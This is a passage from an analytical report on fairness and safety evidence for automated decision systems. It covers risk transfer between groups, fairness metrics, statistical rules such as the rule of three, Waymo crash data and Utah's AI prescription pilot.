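Suppose human decision-makers cause 100 serious harms per million decisions in each of two groups. The larger group receives 900,000 decisions a year and the smaller 100,000, so the larger group suffers 90 harms a year and the smaller 10. A new system cuts the rate to 40 per million for the larger group but raises it to 200 per million for the smaller. The larger group then suffers 36 harms a year and the smaller 20, so the total falls from 100 to 56 even though the smaller group's risk doubles.

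This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who wants a better average gains most by working on common cases. Cutting the larger group's harm rate by 10 per million prevents nine harms a year, while the same cut for the smaller group prevents one.

The German ethics panel's vaccination argument, that people would accept the bargain before knowing who the victims will be, doesn't work well here. Someone who didn't know which group she was in would accept the system because it would lower her risk from 100 to 56 per million. But if the smaller group consists of wheelchair users, they already know they are in it.

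### Four rules for distributing risk

A regulator may have options besides keeping the old process or adopting the new system for everyone. For example, the system could decide cases only for the larger group, or its developer could retrain it to treat both groups equally well, though it would then treat the larger group somewhat less well than before.

| Option | Larger group's harms per million | Smaller group's harms per million | Total harms a year |
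|---|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The system decides every case | 40 | 200 | 56 |
| The system decides for the larger group, people for the smaller | 40 | 100 | 46 |
| A retrained system decides every case | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Four rules give different verdicts:

- Minimising the total favours dividing the cases, with 46 harms. If nobody can divide them, it favours the original system, with 56.
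- A group floor, under which no group may fare worse than under the baseline, excludes only the original system deciding every case. It does not choose among the other options, so a regulator has to combine it with another rule.
- Equalising the groups' rates allows either people or the retrained system. It gives no reason to prefer 60 harms to 100, and it excludes dividing the cases, even though that leaves neither group worse off than before.
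- Minimising the worst-off group's risk favours the retrained system, because neither group's rate is above 60.

Ensuring that no group is made worse off conflicts with minimizing total harm less often than one might expect. If a group fares worse when the system decides than when people do, leaving that group's cases to people also reduces total harm. A benefits agency could do this by having officials decide all claims that involve a disability supplement. Sorting claims by type is legally safer than sorting them by the claimant's race or disability.

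A robotaxi can't hand over to a human driver whenever it meets a pedestrian from a group it handles badly, so the regulator has to choose between the original system and the retrained one. Retraining prevents 14 harms a year in the smaller group and causes 18 more in the larger group. The net increase of four harms a year seems acceptable, since the larger group is still much safer than it was with human drivers.

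Minimising the worst-off group's risk is harder to defend when the cases can be divided. Compared with dividing them, using the retrained system leads to four fewer harms in the smaller group but 18 more in the larger one. A regulator might still choose the retrained system if the smaller group were already badly disadvantaged, but not merely because the two groups' rates of harm differ.

### Whether equality can make everyone worse off

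A developer could also equalise the rates by making the system worse for the larger group, until both groups suffered 200 harms per million. This would increase total harm and benefit nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality. No regulator would do it on purpose, but one that insisted on equal rates might reject a system with rates of 40 and 60 and leave both groups at 100, which is worse for both.

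The usual reply is that people who value equality can value other things too, so they can count a gap against a system and still prefer an unequal 40 and 60 to an equal 100 and 100. Parfit described another view, which gives extra weight to helping people who are worse off and never favours hurting one group when nobody benefits. A gap is also a useful warning, because the developer may have neglected a group that it could easily help.

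Equality matters more for some harms than for others. A pedestrian is no worse off when a cyclist becomes safer, whereas a job applicant may well be worse off if hiring software gets better at recognising other applicants' talents but not hers, because they are competing for the same job.

### Risk transfer on the roads

Koopman and Widen adapt Koopman's school-crossing example so that every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's suggestion that a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, despite saving 900 lives overall. In a third case, automated cars crash repeatedly at emergency scenes, and public pressure forces the manufacturer to change the software before anyone knows whether human drivers do worse there. This case might not be a risk transfer. A cluster of victims is a good reason to look for a fault,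 but showing that the group's risk has risen requires a baseline for that same group.

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, written by 14 independent experts in 2020, recommends that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Cleaner air or less congestion cannot make up for an increase in physical harm. The rule applies to each new model or update, so a developer can't offset a bad update with the good record of its other cars. Such a rule would require Waymo to check changes like its August 2025 update, after which its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses.

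Britain's draft is looser. Under Principle 6 in the Department for Transport's consultation paper, vehicles should improve safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not explain what an increase must be proportionate to. Elsewhere the paper is stricter, and states that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group.

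Doubling a group's risk would presumably be disproportionate. But suppose the smaller group's rate rose only from 100 to 105 while the larger group's fell to 40. The European rule would forbid the system, while the British one might allow it. Allowing it could be justified, because the smaller group would suffer one extra harm every two years and the larger group would avoid 54 every year. But if "disproportionate" is left undefined, a developer can argue afterwards that whatever happened was proportionate. A regulator that wants some flexibility could instead set a figure, such as 5%, and require the developer to show that it could not protect the group at reasonable cost.

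A floor also allows existing inequalities to continue. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than White ones for drivers to let them cross. A robotaxi that made Black pedestrians wait just as long would still meet the floor. The European Commission's experts therefore added a separate recommendation to reduce existing inequalities. For example, if cyclists die at a disproportionate rate for the time they spend on the road, regulators could require developers to show how their cars lower that risk.

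### Evidence of unequal performance

A car can endanger a group of people by failing to detect them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, in which two people had independently labelled the pedestrians by age and gender. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, but the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The detectors probably miss children more often because children take up less of the image.

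Skin tone made little difference in the one dataset with enough light-skinned and dark-skinned people to compare, where the detectors missed 30.2% and 29.7% of them respectively. However, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence of a gap is therefore much stronger for age than for skin tone. Lighting can also create a gap that an average hides. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

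These were research detectors working from single camera images, so none of this shows how often a robotaxi would miss a child. A robotaxi gets many successive views of the same person and may also have laser and radar sensors. Changing Lanes argues that regulators should require more than one type of sensor, partly to protect the people whom cameras detect badly.

The framework from Families for Safe Streets that contains the Gain and Guard Rule would also make equal detection across skin tones, ages, body types and mobility devices a condition of certification. The results from Li and colleagues show a danger in judging this by the size of the gap:

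| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |

CSP had the smallest age gap of the eight detectors, but it missed almost twice as many children as Faster RCNN. A regulator who wanted to protect children would do better to set a maximum miss rate for each group than to limit the gap between groups.

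Software may also treat people differently after detecting them. Yoldas and colleagues used a model to turn real street images into 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, which they checked by hand. They then added details such as gender or disability and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model, stopped 92% of the time when the description did not mention gender and 61% of the time when the pedestrian was a woman. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed, while Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of them and at least 99.6% of people in every other disability category. For GPT-4o, a much larger model, most differences were not statistically significant. Three of the four models were small and none was driving a car, so the test is best treated as a check for developers to run before letting a language model make such decisions.

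Some American states have held back algorithms in child protection for fear of unequal treatment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at one agency. Social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care, but only for some of the families reported to the agency. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in these families. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

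Social workers still made every decision, so the trial did not test automated decisions. Grimon and Mills estimated that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers who could consult it, both in preventing harm and in treating groups equally. That estimate comes from a model, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial of the algorithm alone. The trial does show that a tool trained on records that are probably biased can still help disadvantaged children.

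### The four-fifths rule

American hiring guidelines from 1978 contain a simple test for unequal treatment. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact. If software recommends 60% of men and 45% of women for interview, the ratio is 75% and the software fails the test.

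National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that an employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

The test is easy to apply, but it compares selections rather than mistakes, so it can't show whether the software overlooked qualified women or fewer qualified women applied. It also examines one employer at a time, so it misses people whom many firms reject. And it doesn't detect unequal risks of rare harms. In the two-group example, 99.996% of the system's decisions about the larger group cause no serious harm, compared with 99.98% for the smaller group. The ratio is almost exactly 1, so the system passes, although the smaller group faces five times the risk.

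The rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines conflict with civil rights law and raise constitutional concerns. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the department objected that the guidelines could make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to make decisions by race or sex. This is a reasonable worry about a rule based only on who gets hired. It applies less to measuring errors, which an employer can often reduce with a better test.

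On 16 October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, submitted for final review a rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the EEOC expected the change to take effect in January 2027. Workers can still sue, because liability for unjustified disparities comes from the Civil Rights Act itself. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' requirement to keep data that allows analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. That could matter more for a group floor than losing the four-fifths rule, because an employer can't tell whether a group is worse off without knowing who belongs to it.

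### Why measures of fairness conflict

Measuring errors instead of selections raises another problem, because a system often can't equalise every kind of error across groups. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims that may be wrong, and investigators later establish which claims were wrong. Groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, but wrong claims are twice as common in group A, perhaps because its members have irregular earnings that are hard to report.

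| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong claims that the software flags | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the agency could fairly claim that it means the same thing in each. But people in group A who have done nothing wrong are more than twice as likely to face an investigation as innocent people in group B, and a claimant in group A could fairly complain about that.

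Better programming alone would not remove the conflict, unless the flags became perfect. The four quantities are related by simple arithmetic:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here f is the share of correct claims that the software flags, p is the share of all claims that are wrong, v is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of wrong claims that the software flags. For group A, f is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, f must also differ, unless every flag is right or the software flags no wrong claims.

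The agency could lower group A's false-flag rate to 2.2% and keep flags equally reliable, but the software could then catch only about 36% of group A's wrong claims, compared with 80% of group B's. Alternatively, the agency could level down again by raising group B's false-flag rate to 5% while still catching 80% of wrong claims. Only 64% of group B's flags would then be right, and 25 more innocent people would face investigation.

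Alexandra Chouldechova proved this result for yes-or-no predictions in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a version for risk scores. Their first condition was calibration, meaning that in each group, 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the problem. The second was that people with the problem have the same average score in both groups, and the third was that people without it do too. They showed that all three conditions can hold only if the problem is equally common in both groups, meaning they have the same base rate, or if the software predicts perfectly.

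The theorem therefore rules out a standard that requires all of these kinds of equality from an imperfect system when base rates differ, but it does not determine which kind to give up. For benefits, equal false-flag rates probably deserve priority, because a wrongful investigation can leave an innocent family without its income, while the agency can often recover a missed overpayment later.

The theorem doesn't rule out a group floor either, which compares each group with its own baseline rather than with the other group. If officials used to flag 10% of correct claims in group A and 6% in group B, both groups are better off with the software. An agency can't use the theorem to excuse leaving a group worse off than before.

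The agency should also check whether the recorded base rates match the true ones. If officials investigated group A more often in the past, they would have found more wrong claims there even if the true rates were equal. Software calibrated to those records would then wrongly rate group A as higher risk.

### Choosing the groups

The obvious groups are those protected by discrimination law, including those defined by race, sex, age and disability. Koopman and Widen add people whose circumstances put them at risk, such as road workers, cyclists and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing. Someone may belong to such a group for only an hour. For example, a car that ignores traffic cones endangers a construction worker only while he is on the road.

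Some of the riskiest circumstances have no familiar name. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors tended to miss people seen from the side, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road. They also tended to miss people whose lower body was hidden, as it often is by a parked car. At one setting, hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 29 percentage points for a detector called ALFNet, but by only 6 for Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN also had the lowest miss rate overall and was the most consistent across groups, so in this case protecting the group would not have made anyone else worse off.

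A regulator can't protect every conceivable group, because the people a system harmed can always be called a group in hindsight. A floor should apply to groups that someone could identify before the decision, because their members face a higher risk and could know about it and object. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a system is equally safe for 40 groups, and each of 40 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 87%.

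The regulator should therefore publish the list before testing. It can start with legally protected groups and add any that engineers or the people affected have a specific reason to worry about. The list should also include combinations of groups, since a system may treat women and disabled people acceptably on average but fail disabled women. Changing Lanes proposes that American states agree on a shared list of operating domains, with a minimum amount of data for each. Because deaths within a single domain are too rare to measure reliably, it would judge each domain by crashes, injuries, insurance claims and unlawful driving instead. The same approach would work for groups of people. The regulator should be able to add a group later in response to complaints, but the suspicion should then be tested on new data, because the cases that prompted it will make the system's results for that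 group look bad.

### Present people and future people

Koopman and Widen point out that a developer can also transfer risk over time, by exposing today's road users to an immature system so that future road users will have a better one. Suppose people cause 100 harms a year, and a new system would cause 120 a year for two years and 50 a year after that. Over ten years, the system would cause 640 harms, while people would cause 1,000.

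The improvement may never come, and if the developer gives up after two years, 40 people will have been harmed with no later benefit. Success would prevent 400 harms over the following eight years, so on expected harm alone, deployment is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. This rule is very permissive, and an optimistic developer could use it to justify many harmful deployments. RAND's argument for early deployment does not go this far, because the cars it considers are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale.

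Koopman and Widen also ask how much to discount future benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing a harm 20 years from now counts for only about 55% as much as preventing one today. Discounting for the chance that the benefit never arrives makes sense, but explaining why an injury should matter less merely because it happens later is much harder.

Many of the people at risk today will still be using the roads in ten years, which makes the exchange of early risk for later benefit fairer. But an 85-year-old pedestrian bears the early risk and may see little of the benefit. Unlike a volunteer in a medical trial, she can't opt out, because the cars are on her street. Koopman and Widen warn that people in historically disadvantaged areas would probably receive less compensation if a test car injured them, which could make it cheaper for companies to take risks there.

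The European Commission's experts concluded that experiments should not endanger road users' lives, and recommended testing in stages, with measures such as safety drivers and geographical limits. If the developer in the example could learn as much from 5% of cases, the two bad years would cause two extra harms instead of 40. A benefits agency can usually avoid even those two by running the software alongside its officials and acting only on the officials' decisions. Comparing the two sets of decisions lets the agency improve the software without any claimant losing money to its early mistakes.

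## How much evidence each claim needs

Trying a system on 5% of cases limits the harm it can do but also slows learning. If an agency makes a million decisions a year, the trial covers 50,000 of them. If none of those causes serious harm, the system could be nearly harmless, or it could be no better than people and have avoided serious harm by chance. A regulator deciding whether to extend the trial needs to know how high the true rate of harm might be.

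### The rule of three

Suppose each decision has the same small probability p of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

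p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes 50,000 decisions without a serious harm, the regulator can use the rule of three to be 95% confident that its rate of serious harm is below 60 per million decisions. People cause 100 per million, so the regulator can be at least as confident that the system causes serious harm less often than people do.

The 3 becomes 4.7 after one harm, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. One harm in 50,000 decisions gives a limit of 95 per million, just below the human rate of 100, but two give a limit of 126. A system with a true rate of 50 per million would cause 2.5 harms in the trial on average, and has about a 29% chance of causing one or none. So a year-long trial would usually fail to show that a system is better than people, even if it causes half as much harm.

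A trial therefore has to be long enough for good systems to pass as well as for bad ones to fail. The number of decisions it needs is roughly

n = (1.645√h₀ + 0.842√h₁)² / (h₀ − h₁)²

Here h₀ is the human rate of harm and h₁ is the system's true rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance that a system no better than people passes by luck, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance that a system with the lower rate h₁ passes (the trial's power). For rates of 100 and 50 per million, n is about 200,000 decisions. People would cause about 20 serious harms in that many, and the system passes if it causes 12 or fewer.

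The number rises quickly as the promise becomes stricter or covers fewer people. In each row below, the system really does cause half as many harms as people:

| Promise | Total decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer harms than people | 200,000 |
| At least 10% fewer | 290,000 |
| At least 25% fewer | 650,000 |
| At least 40% fewer | 3.5 million |
| Fewer harms for a group that receives 1% of decisions | 20 million |
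| At least 25% fewer for that group | 65 million |

If a developer promises a 50% reduction and the system achieves exactly that, it will look worse than promised in about half of trials, so no trial could reliably prove the claim. To reliably prove any given reduction, the developer needs a system that achieves a larger one.

The 20 million decisions needed for one group amount to 20 years of decisions. If ten such groups each need separate proof, and each test has an 80% chance of succeeding, a system that halves harm for everyone has only about an 11% chance of passing all ten. A regulator that insisted on full proof for every group before authorising a system would reject most good ones. It could start with a weaker requirement, such as that no group's rate is more than 1.5 times the human rate. Showing this takes about 7 million decisions instead of 20 million, and the regulator can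 tighten the limit as records accumulate.

All these figures assume that harms are independent. If one faulty update can harm 2,000 people at once, the regulator has to count updates instead of decisions. Showing that fewer than 1 update in 100 is faulty takes about 300 updates without a fault, however many decisions the system makes after each one.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

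Proving in the same way that a fleet is ten times as safe as human drivers takes 2.75 billion miles without a death. A fleet exactly that safe would probably fail the test, because we would expect three deaths over that distance and only a 5% chance of none.

Proving a small improvement takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but objects that RAND and others used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection matters little here, since human drivers would cause more than 50 deaths over 5 billion miles. A bigger problem is that a fleet that was 20% safer would have slightly less than a 50% chance of proving it over that distance. For an 80% chance, it would need about 13 billion miles.

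Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show how often self-driving cars would kill or injure people before the cars went on sale. This conclusion has held up well for deaths. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered nearly 275 million miles, but they did so by operating as a taxi service, not through testing before launch.

### What the robotaxi record proves

On 24 September 2026, Waymo published results for 271.3 million miles that its cars travelled without a human driver through the end of June. The results cover five metropolitan areas and compare crashes on surface streets, not freeways.

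| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

Human drivers cover billions of miles in those cities, far more than Waymo, but the size of that gap has little effect on the precision of the comparison. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller total. When Waymo recalculated one result as if human drivers had covered anywhere from 100 million miles to trillions, the result's precision hardly changed.

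The evidence on injuries is very strong. Waymo raises the injury rate it uses for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. For serious injuries, a fleet with a true average of up to 7.8 crashes could have a record of three, so the record supports a reduction of at least 87%. That makes Waymo at least 7.5 times as safe as human drivers on serious injuries, with a best estimate of about 19 times. Even this record does not prove the tenfold margin in the Gain and Guard Rule, because a fleet exactly ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a 17% chance of a record this good.

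Most of this evidence comes from Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government, from July 2021 to December 2024. These reports include scrapes that most people would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They included the doubtful cases.

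Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, a reduction of 81%. The method relies on judgement, but it gives nearly the same reduction in injuries as Waymo's own method.

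Austin was the exception, with 3.60 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.48 for people. Waymo's figure came from just two crashes, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the early result was probably chance. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo had 19% more crashes with cyclists than human drivers had, but this was based on only three crashes. In the newer and larger data, Waymo had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. A regulator applying a group floor to the early figures would have had too little data to conclude either that Waymo had violated it or that there was no problem.

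Neither source proves much about deaths. The study by Teoh and colleagues includes no fatal crashes by driverless cars in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair description.

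### New software, empty cars and new cities

Koopman has objected that the total combines many versions of the software, that robotaxis often travel empty, and that a good record in one city may not carry over to another.

Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent and that separating them by software release would weaken the statistics. It adds that researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' versions of a technology, such as automatic braking, and that it assesses every release before using it. The statistical argument is good for deaths but poor for injuries. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-running cities. At its current injury rate, it would need less than 2 million miles to show that a new release caused fewer injury crashes than people, and about 14 million for serious injuries. Waymo could therefore publish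 separate results for each major release within about a month. These results would still miss some faults. For example, the August 2025 update that led its cars to pass stopped school buses caused no known collisions, so crash rates would not have revealed the problem.

The objection about empty cars is correct, but they explain only part of the improvement. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Only 6 of those injured or might have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the car. If the empty cars' crashes had done so as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the reduction compared with human drivers about 66% instead of 75%. Waymo also points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag inflated were 82% rarer than with human drivers. Having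 fewer people in cars is arguably a benefit too, unless the empty cars add to traffic.

The figures for each city help with the third objection:

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
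| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate varies much less than the human rate, so its percentage advantage depends mostly on how dangerous the local drivers are. Good results in all five cities are a reason for optimism about a similar sixth city. But none of the five gets much snow, and in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to operate without drivers in Denver, which does. The table also can't support a claim about freeways, where Waymo's cars later drove into construction zones. Teoh and colleagues warned against applying their results to new locations or to other companies, most of which do not publish the mileage needed for such a comparison.

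### Utah's prescription renewals

Medicine has nothing like 271 million miles of records. Around the start of 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic handle prescription renewals, under a temporary exemption from state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

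- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals of one class, the rule of three would limit the error rate only to 1.2%, or 12,000 per million. The agreement requires just 250 patients altogether, for a list of 192 drugs in nine classes. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a dangerous bleed. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about seven of the 250 would be taking one of these. Seven correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as about 35%, using the exact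 formula because the shortcut of 3/n is too rough for such a small number. If doctors found no serious errors in the second phase either, the overall limit would fall to 0.24%.

Doctronic's application also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time and the AI never invented clinical information. By the same rule, the AI could still invent clinical information in up to 0.6% of such consultations. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing prescriptions.

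In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. The department promised that the system would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but does not state a passing score.

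According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in the first three months. Where doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The office had no robust evidence of benefits and wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

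In May, the state released results for the first five months, and press accounts gave two different rates of agreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overcautious about a third of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that either the first doctor or a second one considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

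The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. A fair test would also send the second doctor some of the renewals the first had approved.

Neither figure measures the rate of harm. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a danger it had never asked the patient about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but two doctors working from the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. Calling some of the patients and checking their records would give better evidence than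 more agreement scores.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state's pilots also included systems from Legion, Nolla and August AI. Doctronic's record cannot show that any of these is safe.

### Near misses and milder harms

When serious harms are too rare to count, a regulator can count something more common that usually precedes them. For a car, this might be hard braking or running a red light. For a prescription system, it might be a renewal that a pharmacist questions, which Utah plans to track in its second phase. If there are 50 of these near misses for every serious harm, a trial that compares near misses needs about 4,000 decisions instead of 200,000.

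Near misses are useful for comparing a system with people only if they are about as likely to end in harm when the system is deciding as when a person is. Suppose a system has half as many near misses as people do, but each is three times as likely to end in harm. Its near-miss record looks twice as good, but it causes 50% more harm. A developer should therefore check that near misses predict harms as soon as enough harms have occurred to do so.

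Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes suggests a similar reduction in deaths, if the share of injury crashes that are fatal is the same for Waymo as for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes also seem to be milder, since only about 1 in 60 is serious, compared with about 1 in 18 for the human drivers in its comparison. A large reduction in deaths is therefore likely, though a rare software fault at high speed could still cause deaths that could not be predicted from the milder crashes.

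In public benefits, the rate of small mistakes may predict little about the risk of large ones. An agency could halve its arithmetic errors and then introduce an unlawful rule like Robodebt's income averaging.

### Simulation and earlier evidence

Simulation lets developers study dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it would not repeat the mistakes that kill people now, such as speeding or driving drunk. But these reconstructions test the software only in situations that people handled badly. They would not test whether it drives between cones into a closed lane unless a human driver had caused a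 fatal crash that way.

Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with a record of actual use. Suppose that, after reviewing a system's design and simulations, a regulator is 90% confident that its rate of serious harm is no higher than 10 per million. The regulator then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that fit this belief. If the system is good, its rate is exactly 10 per million, and if it isn't, its rate is just above the human 100, where a clean record is easiest to get by luck. After n decisions without a harm, the confidence that the system is at least as safe as people is

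θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence, g is the good rate and b is the human rate. Starting from 90%, the regulator reaches 95% after about 8,300 decisions, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. Starting from 50%, it takes nearly 33,000, so weak earlier evidence saves nothing.

A regulator who was 90% confident that a robotaxi was ten times as safe as people would need about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The method's assumptions are all conservative except the 90%, which is still somebody's judgement. A regulator who started out 95% confident would need no driving at all. People who do not profit from the answer should therefore choose the initial figure and record it before the trial begins.

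### Conformal risk control

A system can also promise less by referring doubtful cases to a person. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way to decide how many cases to refer. Suppose a prescription system gives each renewal a confidence score and sends any that score below a threshold t to a doctor. Doctors have already established the right answer for n past cases. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

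[L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

L₁(t) is the loss the system would have caused in the first past case with threshold t, B is the largest possible loss in one case, and α is the limit on average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong automatic renewal and 0 otherwise, B is 1. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the system can have made at most 9 wrong renewals, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%.

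The extra B is the loss if the next case goes as badly as possible. If that case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss is at most the average over all of them, which is within the limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works.

This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, each with a new selection of past cases, so it is weaker than 95% confidence. With 250 past cases and no errors, the lowest limit the method can support is 1/251, or about 0.4%, whereas the rule of three gives 1.2%. The method still needs a lot of data for rare harms, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 reviewed cases.

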